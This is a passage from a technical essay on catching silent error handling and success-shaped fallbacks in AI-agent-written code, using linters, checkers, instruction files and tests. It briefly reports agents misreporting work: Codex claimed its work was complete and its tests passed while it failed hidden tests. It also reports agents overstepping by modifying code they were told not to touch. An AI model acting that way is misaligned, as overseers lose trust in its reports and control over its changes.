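| 5. Default in the lookup | – | – | – |
| 6. Re-raise with context | – | – | – |
| 7. Batch loop (correct) | – | – | – |

The Semgrep rule reports four of the five faults and neither of the correct versions, so its precision is 100% and its recall 80%. That is much better than any of the linter rules. The Semgrep rule reports the narrow handler because it ignores the exception's type, and it reports version 3 because logging doesn't change what the function returns.

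The rule's perfect precision depends on the examples. Willison's SQLite helper returns `False` if a query fails. If somebody narrowed its handler to database errors, the helper would be correct, but the rule would still match it. Each correct helper of this kind in a project lowers the rule's precision. The rule would also report an exchange-rate function that returns 1.0 when the file is missing, even if the specification asked for this.

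The rule is also easy to get around. If the handler sets `rate = 1.0` and the function returns `rate` after the block, the pattern no longer matches. Catching that would require tracking the value through the function. Gu and colleagues list Semgrep among the tools that match syntax trees, with only limited analysis across functions. A project could catch version 5 by adding a pattern for any lookup with a constant default, but that would also report every optional setting with a sensible default, so precision might fall a lot.

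Custom checks are more likely to work when they cover a narrow kind of program. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. Before the agent submits a script, a checker looks for four kinds of mistake, including silently swallowed exceptions, and returns its findings for repair. The checker flagged none of 158 reference solutions. The paper cautions that it could still raise false positives on other scripts, and a test on correct scripts can't show how many swallowed exceptions it would miss.

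### Building a checker from real failures

A group at the University of Toronto extended the use of purpose-built checkers from studying failures to finding new bugs. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures in five systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They called 48 of the failures catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data.

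Incorrect handling of an error that the software had already detected led to 92% of the catastrophic failures, compared with 25% of the others. In 35% of the catastrophic cases the mistake was simple enough to spot without knowing the system:

- In 25%, the handler ignored the error or only logged it.
- In 8%, a handler for a very general type shut down the whole system over an error that was not fatal.
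- In 2%, the handler contained a "TODO" comment where the code should have been.

All but one of the ignored errors had been logged, which is relevant to Ruff's BLE001 because it accepts a broad handler if it logs the traceback. In HBase, for example, a program splitting a large table removed the old record before creating the new ones. When the split failed, the handler logged "split failed" and the data was lost. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry the split.

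The shutdown cases show the danger of making every error stop the program. In HDFS, a handler meant for incompatible software versions caught every kind of error and exited, so a brief fault in the central server shut down every storage server.

Yuan and colleagues turned the three kinds of mistake into rules for a checker called Aspirator. It reads compiled Java code instruction by instruction, works out which exceptions each instruction can throw, and finds the handler that would catch them. It then reports three things:

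- a handler that is empty or only logs
- a handler that catches several kinds of exception through a general type and aborts the program
- a handler with a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment

Aspirator also checks the code after an empty handler. If the `try` block was supposed to set a variable and the next lines check whether the variable was set, Aspirator reports nothing, because the program handles the failure there. The researchers also configured it to ignore exceptions during shutdown or clean-up, and missing-file exceptions, most of which did not indicate a real error.

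Developers could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems by using Aspirator and fixing what it found. That isn't an independent test, because the checker's rules came from the same failures. Aspirator was also run on current versions of nine systems, which contained 36,745 handlers. It took at most 15 seconds per system and produced 615 reports, so it flagged fewer than 2% of the handlers. Of the 121 bugs it found, 66 were in five systems that the failure study had not covered, which suggests that the rules work beyond the failures they came from.

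Aspirator's precision depends on what counts as a real fault. The researchers classed a report as a bug only if they were sure the handler could cause a failure, and as a false positive only if they were sure it could not. Everything uncertain became a "bad practice":

| Class | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug | 121 | 20% |
| Bad practice | 379 | 62% |
| False positive | 115 | 19% |

Precision is therefore somewhere between 20% and 81%. The researchers sent the developers 87 cases first classed as bad practice. The developers confirmed or fixed 58 and rejected 17, which the researchers moved to the false positives. If the remaining bad practices were real at the same rate (58 of the 75 they judged), Aspirator's overall precision would be about 70%. It could be lower if the researchers reported the clearest cases first.

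Most of the false positives occurred because Aspirator does not follow calls into other functions. A program might call one function to set a value and another to check it, and Aspirator could not connect the two. Developers also disagreed about what was worth fixing. One replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". Developers did fix another case, in which an empty handler had the comment "Will never happen" but an integer overflow could trigger the exception and lead to data loss.

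Aspirator's rules would report none of the seven versions. Version 3 logs the exception and then returns a number, so it doesn't count as a handler that only logs. The failures in the 2014 study came from people who left handlers unfinished, whereas agents more often write a complete handler that supplies a plausible value.

### AIRA's fifteen checks

Parris designed AIRA for that kind of code. It parses Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files and applies fixed rules, with an optional language model for extra findings. Thirteen of its 15 checks are automatic, and the other two require a person. Each check can pass, fail or return "unknown", and Parris advises treating "unknown" as a failure in critical software until somebody reviews it. The last two columns of the table below show the failures by check in his comparison of 955 AI-attributed and 955 human files.

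| Check | What it looks for | AI | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C01 | success reported after a critical operation failed | not given | not given |
| C02 | silent loss of audit records | not given | not given |
| C03 | swallowed exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| C04 | fallbacks scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| C05 | settings that switch off safeguards | not given | not given |
| C06 | `None` that may mean "absent" or "failed" | 30 | 32 |
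| C07 | duplicate logic that has drifted apart | left to a person | left to a person |
| C08 | background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |
| C09 | weaker safety outside production | 23 | 13 |
| C10 | start-up that continues after a failure | not given | not given |
| C11 | decisions that depend on random settings | not given | not given |
| C12 | output whose source nobody can trace | left to a person | left to a person |
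| C13 | degraded results presented as normal | 43 | 45 |
| C14 | fewer tests for failures than for success | not given | not given |
| C15 | repeated writes without protection against duplicates | not given | not given |

The comparison matched files by language and size, and took at most four human files from any one repository. AI files averaged 0.435 high-severity findings each, 1.8 times the human average of 0.242. The AI rate was higher in all three languages, with the largest ratio in Python (0.293 against 0.129). Failures of the exception-handling check were 42% more common in the AI files. Parris gives check-level counts for only six checks and doesn't break them down by severity, so it is unclear how much of the overall gap comes from exception handling.

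The near tie on fallbacks (33 against 35) is surprising because fallbacks are one of the main complaints about agents. But the check is a heuristic that looks for fallbacks spread across a program, so it may miss a single unwanted default like the one in version 5.

An earlier pilot with 300 AI files and 300 human files shows how much such results can depend on the sample. It found 0.267 high-severity findings per AI file and 0.203 per human file. In Python the two groups were almost equal, at 0.11 and 0.12. Both studies took their AI files from AIDev, a public dataset of changes by agents, yet the Python rate for AI files was more than twice as high in the larger study. One file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the pilot's human-written TypeScript files. The larger study has a better control group, drawn from 279 repositories instead of 21, but it doesn't match files by kind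 of software, and code that calls outside services needs more handlers than code that formats dates.

Parris also scanned six systems from the development environment where he first noticed the pattern. AIRA produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files, 1,239 of them for swallowed exceptions. He presents these results as a description of that environment and does not compare them with results for human-written code.

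The main weakness in all three studies is that Parris reports no manual check of a sample of AIRA's findings to measure how many were real faults. He acknowledges that some of the flagged behaviour is intentional and that the severity ratings are heuristic. In the six-system scan, 11 of the 13 automatic checks each gave all their findings the same severity. A "high severity" rating therefore mostly reflects which check fired and is a poor guide to how much damage a particular handler could do.

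The comparison between AI and human files can be valid even if precision is low, as long as precision is about the same for both groups. If half the findings in each group were false, the ratio would still be 1.8. But if precision were 50% for AI files and 90% for human files, both would have about 0.218 real findings per file and the difference would disappear. There's no reason to expect that pattern, but the study doesn't rule it out.

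### When a language model disagrees with the scanner

Before he extended the scan to six systems, Parris had scanned the largest one and asked a language model, minimax-m2, to apply the same checks to its code. He reports that the scanner produced 44 findings for every one from the model. This ratio matches a single directory, where the counts were 222 and 5. For the whole repository the model found nothing and the scanner 3,297, but the prompt was too long and the software had cut part of it off. The three single files, which the model received in full, are the fairest test:

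| File | Scanner findings | Model findings | Checks the scanner failed | Of these, passed by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `critic_infrastructure.py` | 34 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| `deliberation.py` | 26 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| `startup.py` | 29 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The scanner reported 89 findings and the model reported 6, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Parris calls the model's passes "suppression" and argues that models overlook hidden failures when they review code, just as they hide failures when they write it. This argument assumes that the scanner is right. Without a person's judgement of the files, we can't tell whether the 26 findings in `deliberation.py` are real faults that the model missed or handlers that somebody wanted and the model was right to pass. Three files and one model are also a small basis for a general claim about models as reviewers.

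A hand-labelled sample would help with both problems. Two people who know the specifications could judge a few hundred AIRA findings from AI-written files and a few hundred from human-written files, without knowing who wrote the code. Their labels would show AIRA's precision, whether it differs between the two groups, and which of the findings the model had passed were real.

### From a single fix to a scanner

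People usually write checks like the Semgrep rule after someone has found a bug. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed this process in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs using several language models. Over eight weeks, the project documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic checks reported no problem. Five involved errors that were swallowed or that reached the user without their cause.

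In one incident, an automatic tool added a validation step to eight scripts. The new code used a Python module that the scripts did not import, so each script raised a `NameError`. A handler caught the error and skipped the validation. The tests and syntax checks still passed, even though none of the scripts did the validation.

The project had already fixed the same import mistake in one place two days earlier. Wu concludes that a lesson can go through three stages: a fix for one bug, a written rule for all similar bugs, and a scanner that enforces the rule across the repository. By the end of the study there were 23 written rules and 14 scanners. No problem covered by a scanner had come back, and every problem that did come back had been fixed without a written rule being added. This supports automatic checks, although eight weeks is a short time to look for recurrences.

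Scanners did much less to prevent new kinds of failure. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and judged that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would block 13 from happening again. In 12 of the 15, the original checks missed the problem because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system.

Some failures are also hard to find by checking one function at a time. A daily digest failed for two days with the message "502: Bad Gateway". A provider's free quota had run out, and the provider's response included this reason. The first program wrapped the response in a new error, the second did not read the details, and the third kept only the code and a short reason. Each program passed on the failure, but the person who received the alert couldn't tell what to fix. A rule that accepts any handler that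 re-raises would also have accepted these programs if each had raised a new exception without attaching the old one.

Wu's figures come from one system, and its two operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents themselves. Claude also helped build the system and draft the paper. The figures exclude failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

The most practical lesson is to test each new check by deliberately breaking something it is supposed to catch, which Wu calls sabotage validation. The program that ran the checks read each check's code from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a different field. For months, the program ran an empty piece of code for each of these and recorded a pass. The operators discovered this when they deliberately broke something a new check was supposed to catch and the check still passed. They now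 test every new check this way.

A team adopting the Semgrep rule could do the same by trying to commit version 2 to a test branch. If the gate accepts the commit, the rule may contain a typo or the gate may not be loading the rule. Trying to commit version 7 would test whether the gate wrongly blocks the batch loop, which it should accept.

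## The case for telling the agent to fail loudly

Linters and deeper analysis run after the agent has written the code. Supporters of written instructions would rather keep the agent from writing the unwanted handler in the first place. If the agent never writes version 2 of the exchange-rate function, no tool has to find it, no developer has to judge the warning, and nobody pays for a second attempt.

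They also argue that the agent has information a linter lacks, because it receives the request, the specification and whatever the project has written down. None of the rules tried so far reported the default in version 5, because nothing in the syntax shows that the entry ought to exist. One sentence can tell the agent that every currency on an invoice must have a rate in the file, and another can explain that the batch loop in version 7 should catch everything. The agent can also see whether a request asks for 1.0 when an entry is missing.

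### How a project instruction file reaches the model

A language model retains nothing from earlier sessions. At the start of each session, the agent's software assembles text that includes the vendor's instructions, the project instruction file and the user's request. As the work goes on, the software adds the files the agent opens and the output of its commands. The model generates each new piece of code from all of this text, which is called its context.

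Coding agents differ in which instruction files they load. In the experiments McMillan (2026) describes in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, Claude Code read the CLAUDE.md in the project's top directory at the start of the session and ignored AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md contained the line `@AGENTS.md`. It read a CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory only when the work touched that subdirectory. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that file for durable guidance. A rule in the wrong file may therefore never reach the model, and no error message will appear. A team that sees no effect from a new rule should first check whether the agent loads the file containing it.

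A model can ignore a rule even when the rule is in its context. The request, the code the agent has just read, and habits from training also influence what it does, and they can outweigh the rule. Emphatic wording doesn't change this. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which an agent was told "Do NOT modify any existing code" but changed core configuration files anyway, and the system then failed to boot.

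### What Anthropic and OpenAI recommend

Both companies publish sample instructions about error handling, but the two texts address different faults. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes this line: "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." It also tells the model to trust the project's internal code and validate only at system boundaries, such as user input and external services. Anthropic offers this text to reduce over-engineering by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and advises users of other models to test such instructions before relying on them.

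An agent could follow this advice and still write version 2. A rates file or its yen entry can be missing, so code that handles either case isn't handling an impossible scenario. Anthropic's line should reduce needless code, such as a check on a value that another function in the project already guarantees, but it doesn't settle what the code should do when a real failure occurs.

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* addresses the problem much more directly. Under the heading "No broad catches or silent defaults", it forbids "success-shaped fallbacks" and tells the model to pass errors on or make them visible. A rate of 1.0 is a success-shaped fallback because the caller can't distinguish it from a real rate. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.3-Codex contains the same lines.

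OpenAI's text also has problems. Read literally, the ban on broad `try`/`catch` blocks covers even the re-raise in version 6 and the requested batch loop in version 7. The same list includes an instruction to follow the project's existing patterns, which conflicts with the ban in a project full of broad handlers. Another line bans returning early on invalid input without logging or notification, which an agent might take as permission for version 3, the broad handler with a log.

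### Writing a rule that somebody can check

Suppose the accounts project starts with the instruction "Handle errors properly". An agent that writes version 2 can claim to have followed it, since the program no longer crashes when the file is missing. A reviewer who prefers the plain three-line function can claim that function does too, and neither can use the instruction to settle the disagreement.

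A more useful entry names the forbidden result, the places where a broad handler is right, and what to do everywhere else:

```
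## Errors
- When an operation fails, do not return a default or placeholder value.
  This includes .get(key, default) for entries that must exist. Every
  currency on an invoice must have a rate in rates.json.
- Let the exception reach the caller. To add detail, raise a new
  exception from the original one.
- Only the batch loops in jobs/ may catch Exception and continue. They
  must list every failed item in their report.
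- If a request asks for a particular fallback, write that one and no other.
Reason: a wrong amount in the accounts costs more than a job that stops.
```

A literal reading of the four wordings gives these results for the seven versions:

| Version | "Handle errors properly" | Anthropic's line | OpenAI's lines | Project rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Bare handler | unclear | unclear | forbidden | forbidden |
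| 2. Broad handler | unclear | unclear | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3. Broad handler with log | unclear | unclear | forbidden | forbidden |
| 4. Narrow handler | unclear | unclear | forbidden | forbidden |
| 5. Default in the lookup | unclear | unclear | forbidden | forbidden |
| 6. Re-raise with context | permitted | permitted | unclear | permitted |
| 7. Batch loop (correct) | permitted | permitted | unclear | permitted |

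The project rule separates the five faults from the two correct versions, which no linter rule did. Because it describes a result rather than a syntax pattern, it also covers the handler that the Semgrep rule missed, which sets `rate = 1.0` and returns the variable later. The table shows only which versions the rule's wording covers, and an agent can understand a rule and still break it.

The last line of the rule gives the reason for it, as Anthropic recommends, so that the model can apply the rule to cases the author did not mention. In this project, one such case might be a missing tax rate. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the directives to agents came without a reason.

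Advice differs on whether to phrase rules as prohibitions. Anthropic, writing about the format of answers, suggests telling the model what to do rather than what not to do. According to Ghimire and Damian, Zhang and colleagues found that negative constraints, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", were the most helpful kind of rule. A rule about errors can combine the two approaches, because if it only bans returning 1.0, the agent has to decide what to do instead.

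### How often agents follow their instruction files

No known experiment isolates the effect of a rule about exceptions or fallbacks, so the evidence comes from studies of other instructions. McMillan's study, the closest in method, tested a rule that required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. A script could detect the comment exactly, and agents would not write it by chance. It appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without an instruction file.

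The full study ran Claude Code 1,650 times on five programming tasks in two TypeScript projects, mostly with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a 250-line CLAUDE.md and the rule near the top, 67.7% of functions carried the comment. So the instruction clearly worked, and the agent still left out the comment in about a third of the functions. McMillan then varied the file itself:

| What varied | Settings | Functions with the comment |
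| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | one, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. A further analysis found evidence that length and contradiction had no effect. For position and number of files, the study could have missed an effect of up to about six percentage points. A team therefore has little reason to worry about where in the file to put its error rule, at least in files of up to 500 lines.

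The task affected compliance far more than the file did. When the agent built a new analytics page, 71.3% of its functions had the comment, compared with 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. McMillan warns against concluding that agents follow rules less well when they edit old code, because this was the only editing task and it differed from the others in many ways. Compliance also varied with the project and the model. Under the same settings, it was 56.7% in the larger project and 54.9% with Claude Opus 4.6.

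McMillan found the largest effect only when looking through the data afterwards. Each additional function in a session was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance (the chance that the agent follows the rule divided by the chance that it doesn't). If an agent starts at 80% compliance, its odds are 4 to 1. After ten more functions, they are 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25 to 1, or 69% compliance, and after twenty they are about 1.26 to 1, or 56%.

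Real sessions declined less smoothly. In two thirds of the runs with an instruction file, the agent omitted the comment from at least one function, typically first at the fourth function. After that, it followed the rule about half the time. One of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan had not planned this analysis, so the result needs an independent repeat before anyone relies on the exact figure. The study also used models older than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's current one, and ran each session as a single request, without the back-and-forth of ordinary use.

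Agents write fallbacks readily, whereas nothing in their training conflicts with the arbitrary comment, which suggests they would follow a rule about error handling less often than the comment rule. But an agent that forgets the comment rule always breaks it, while an agent that forgets the error rule breaks it only in functions where it would have written a fallback. Suppose an agent would put an unwanted fallback in 10% of functions, and the rule stops two thirds of them. A project that gains a thousand functions a year would then gain about 33 fallbacks that could hide failures, instead of 100.

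These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the instruction's value depends on what a team needs. It might satisfy a team that wants fewer bad handlers, but it would not satisfy one that can't tolerate a single wrong exchange rate in its accounts.

### Following a rule once and following it every time

McMillan's results seem to conflict with *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that agents follow their instruction files well. The study tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real bugs in popular Python projects, and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent tried the tasks without a file and with a model-generated one, and also tried the new tasks with the developers' own file.

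When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. Use of project-specific tools rose from less than 0.05 times per task to 2.5. This is strong evidence that agents read the files and act on them. But an agent can follow an instruction to use a tool by running it once or twice, whereas a rule about handlers applies to every function. McMillan's agents mostly followed the comment rule somewhere in a session, but not everywhere.

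Gloaguen and colleagues are better known for finding that the files did not make agents significantly better at solving the tasks. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference small enough to arise by chance about one time in five. Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other.

This is a weak objection to an error rule. The researchers counted a task as solved when its tests passed, and a test that supplies a valid rates file passes with both version 2 and the plain function. An instruction could therefore remove every silent fallback without raising the score. The researchers also recommend limiting the files to things an agent can't learn from the project's other documents, such as specific conventions, and a rule that a missing rate must stop the calculation fits that description.

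A little evidence also comes from ordinary projects. Ghimire and Damian describe a study by Cai and colleagues of 160 changes to rules for AI coding tools. The affected code followed the rules more often after the change. Developers said they changed rules mainly to correct the AI's mistakes, usually by adding a prohibition. A team would normally arrive at an error rule the same way. However, a team that has just written a rule is probably also watching for violations, so some of the improvement may come from that vigilance.

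### Turning written rules into checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, accepts that instructions express what a project wants and proposes to enforce them automatically. ContextCov is a program that converts an instruction file into checks in four steps:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" does not apply to the whole project.
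2. A language model rewrites each rule as a sentence that makes sense alone.
3. It sorts the rules into those about commands, those about source code and those about the structure of the project.
4. For most rules, a coding agent writes a short program that detects violations. Rules that need judgement go to a language model, which can issue warnings but can't block anything.

ContextCov runs the checks while the agent works and returns each violation with its location. The agent has up to five rounds to correct its work.

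Sharma tested this on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks with GPT-5.2. The tasks come from 12 projects that had no instruction files, so a model generated an AGENTS.md for each project from its existing documentation and settings. In a third condition, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the changes against AGENTS.md and commented in ordinary language.

| Condition | Final changes with no violation | Tasks solved | Mean time per task |
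| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGENTS.md alone | 67.0% | 53.0% | 328 s |
| AGENTS.md and a model's comments | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 s |
| AGENTS.md and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% | 422 s |

The gap between 67.0% and 88.3% is wide, but ContextCov had an advantage because Sharma scored all three conditions with ContextCov's own checks. Only the agent in the ContextCov condition had seen the checks' reports while it worked. People who judged a sample of 384 reports on the projects' existing code found 82.8% of them correct, so some of the violations in the other conditions may be false positives that ContextCov's agent had learned to avoid.

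The figure for the model's comments is less reliable. The paper reports 151 clean changes out of 300, with 1.01 violations on average, both when those changes were checked by ContextCov and when they were checked by the reviewing model itself. Two such different methods are unlikely to give identical results, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

The higher number of solved tasks is only weak evidence that the checks improve the code. Sharma reports p = 0.031 for the comparison with AGENTS.md alone but did not correct for making three comparisons. A standard correction multiplies the p-value by three, to about 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

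The 67.0% also doesn't measure how much the instructions helped, because every agent had AGENTS.md. It is close to McMillan's 67.7% only by coincidence, since Sharma counted changes that broke none of a project's rules, while McMillan counted functions that followed one rule.

For the accounts project, ContextCov could turn the ban on placeholder values into a rule like the Semgrep one, plus a pattern for defaults in lookups. It could also enforce the exception for the `jobs/` directory, since a program can read a file's path. The line about requested fallbacks would be much harder to convert. A check on source code would block the 1.0 even when the user wanted it, which is the limitation that made a written instruction attractive in the first place.

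Sharma's policy on ambiguity would make this worse, because ContextCov applies the strictest reading of an unclear rule. "Use pnpm", for example, blocks three other package managers throughout the project. An error-handling rule that didn't mention batch jobs would block version 7. Sharma treats such false positives as a prompt to clarify the instructions, which is reasonable if someone is available to do it. Some violations remained even with the checks running, and all of them concerned source code, the category an error-handling rule would fall into.

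### What an error rule can cost

The rule for the accounts project is about 100 words long. The developers' files that Gloaguen and colleagues studied averaged 641 words and raised the cost of a task by up to 19%. Generated files raised it by 20% to 23%. Much of the increase came from agents running more tests, reading more files and reasoning more when they had a file to follow. An error rule adds little to read, but it might lead the agent to spend longer examining what can fail, which would be worthwhile in an accounting program.

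Rules that don't match the code are a more serious problem. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules in instruction files about which parts of a program may use which others. They found that 33 of them (18%) were already broken when they were written, usually by older code, and nearly all stayed broken. The same could easily happen with error handling. If the accounts project's AGENTS.md forbids functions like version 2 but the code contains forty of them, the agent reads forty examples that contradict the rule.

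No study has measured whether agents follow the rule or the older code when the two conflict. In the meantime, the team can add a sentence saying that older code breaks the rule and that new code must not copy it. This takes almost no effort, and it is better than leaving the agent to guess which source is out of date. Somebody also has to update the rule if the batch jobs move out of `jobs/`.

Rules can also conflict with the task. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment began, then gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules for financial and healthcare software. The agents worked through three-step tasks in up to 20 small projects, and hidden tests checked the results. By the last step, Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. The pass rates of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode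 each changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

One line of the file explains the drop. It required a unique key for any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment, so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. Two other lines required the agent to implement exactly what the task asked and to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement. Codex added the key to operations that the tasks had not mentioned, and its programs then rejected ordinary requests without a key, including those from the hidden tests. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because it had written them to fit its reading of the rule.

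The result is less general than the size of the drop suggests. The 11 steps come from only four projects, and each agent attempted each combination once. A different file might have caused problems for a different agent. The experiment also couldn't show whether the rules prevented bugs, because the agents wrote none of the kinds Dhuri's checkers looked for, with or without the file. Still, Codex's reading of the rule was defensible, and the rule's author had not foreseen it.

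McMillan found no harm from contradictory rules, but those rules covered where to put comments, and the agent could ignore one without breaking the program. The conflict in Dhuri affected the program's behavior.

An error rule could go wrong in the same way as Dhuri's. Suppose the accounts project's file contains only "Always fail loudly" and "When in doubt, choose the strictest reading". An agent editing the batch job might then remove the handler from version 7. The first invoice without a rate would stop the whole run, and every invoice after it would stay unbooked until somebody stepped in. The HDFS shutdown in the Toronto group's study had a similar cause. Naming the places where handlers are permitted in the rule makes this less likely. A team can also put a short CLAUDE.md in the `jobs/` directory to explain why the loop catches everything, and Claude Code will load it when the agent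 starts work there.

An experiment on error rules would therefore have to count both kinds of mistake. The same agents could attempt the same tasks with no rule, with "Handle errors properly" and with a specific rule like the one above. Half the tasks would need no handler, and the other half would need one, like the batch job. People who knew the requests would count the unwanted fallbacks in the first half and the missing handlers in the second. If the specific rule cut the fallbacks but doubled the number of batch jobs that stop at the first bad invoice, researchers who counted only fallbacks would see only the improvement.

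## The case for tests that make errors happen

Linters, deeper static analysis and written rules never run the code, so they don't show what the program does when an operation fails. Supporters of testing want to cause the failure and look at the result. If the yen is missing from the rates file and `get_rate("JPY")` returns a number, the function has hidden the failure, whether through a bare handler, a narrow handler or a default in the lookup. Yuan and colleagues make the same argument in the title of their study of catastrophic failures, *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*.

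A test that makes an error happen also covers code that no rule was written to match, such as the handler that the Semgrep rule misses because 1.0 is first stored in a variable.

### Two tests for the exchange-rate function

pytest, a widely used testing tool for Python, provides `pytest.raises` for errors that a test expects. The test passes if the code inside the block raises the named exception. If the code finishes normally, the test fails with the message "DID NOT RAISE". The two tests below work in a temporary folder, so they don't touch the real rates file:

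```python
import pytest
from rates import get_rate

def test_missing_file(tmp_path, monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.chdir(tmp_path)              # an empty folder
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        get_rate("JPY")

def test_missing_currency(tmp_path, monkeypatch):
    (tmp_path / "rates.json").write_text('{"EUR": 1.08}')
    monkeypatch.chdir(tmp_path)
    with pytest.raises(KeyError):
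        get_rate("JPY")
```

The plain three-line function passes both tests. Versions 1 to 6 give these results:

| Version | Missing file | Missing currency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Bare handler | fails | fails |
| 2. Broad handler | fails | fails |
| 3. Broad handler with log | fails | fails |
| 4. Narrow handler | fails | fails |
| 5. Default in the lookup | passes | fails |
| 6. Re-raise with context (correct) | fails | fails |

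In the first five rows, "fails" means the function returned 1.0 instead of raising an error. The tests therefore expose the narrow handler and the defaulted lookup, which none of the linter rules reported.

Version 6 fails because it raises a `RuntimeError`, while the tests expect the original exception types. The function is correct, so these two failures are false positives. The tests should accept either type and check that the message identifies the problem:

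```python
    # missing file
    with pytest.raises((FileNotFoundError, RuntimeError), match="rates.json|JPY"):

    # missing currency
    with pytest.raises((KeyError, RuntimeError), match="JPY"):
```

Version 6 now passes both tests, and each of the five faulty versions still fails at least one. Precision and recall are therefore 100% on these six versions, but whoever wrote the tests already knew which failures to try. A handler that catches only the error for a damaged file and returns 1.0 would pass both tests. Detecting it would require a third test with a damaged file.

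### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A test that expects an error can pass without checking anything useful. Ruff has three rules for this, and each of the blocks below breaks one of them:

```python
with pytest.raises(Exception):           # B017
    get_rtae("JPY")

with pytest.raises(ValueError):          # PT011
    get_rate("JPY")

with pytest.raises(KeyError):            # PT012
    account = load_accounts()["Tokyo"]
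    get_rate(account.currency)
```

In the first block, the author misspelled the function's name. Python raises a `NameError`, which is a kind of `Exception`, so the test passes without calling `get_rate`. It would pass even if the project contained version 1. B017 reports tests that expect `Exception` or `BaseException` without checking the message.

The second block is meant for a damaged file. Python raises a kind of `ValueError` for damaged JSON, but also for a file in the wrong text encoding or text that it can't convert to a number. PT011 requires a `match` argument so that the test also checks the error message. By default, PT011 covers only a short list of general exception types, which includes `ValueError` but not `KeyError` or `RuntimeError`. A project can add others.

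The third block contains too much code. If there is no account named "Tokyo", the first line raises the `KeyError` and `get_rate` never runs. PT012 requires a single simple statement inside the block.

An agent can satisfy the lint rules B017 and PT011 by adding `match=".*"`, which accepts any error message. A more reliable check is to run each new test once against version 2 and confirm that it fails, as Wu does when he deliberately breaks something to test each new scanner.

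### How many handlers the tests reach

Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, ran the test suites of 25 Python systems with a tool that recorded every exception. The systems included the web framework Flask and 15 modules of Python's standard library. Of the 5,372 methods that the tests executed, 21.4% raised at least one exception. For the median method in that group, one call in ten raised an exception. The study doesn't estimate how many of the other methods could have failed.

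A test can also run a handler without checking what it does. When a function catches its own exception, only the return value reaches the test. Flask has a function that checks whether a file path lies inside a given folder and returns `False` when Python raises a `ValueError`. The exception occurred in 441 of the 448 calls during testing. This handler is correct, because the exception just means that the path is outside the folder. Counting exceptions during a test run therefore doesn't show how many real failures a project tests.

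The main evidence on agents' code comes from Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026). *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* examined 4,882 pull requests by five agents, 4,350 in Python and 532 in Java. They came from the AIDev dataset, which Parris also used. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 2,176 (49.6%) also changed tests.

The researchers then measured coverage, the share of lines that run during testing. They could do this only for merged pull requests in projects that they managed to build:

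| Measure | Python | Java |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests with coverage results | 1,664 | 213 |
| Changed lines that the existing tests ran | 27.0% | 61.5% |
| Pull requests with test changes where those changes raised coverage | 22.5% of 605 | 35.9% of 64 |
| Added try-catch lines that no test ran | 81.0% of 1,356 | 86.0% of 43 |
| Added `raise` or `throw` lines that no test ran | 82.3% of 536 | 67.5% of 80 |
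| Added assignments that no test ran | 63.1% of 9,472 | 16.1% of 671 |

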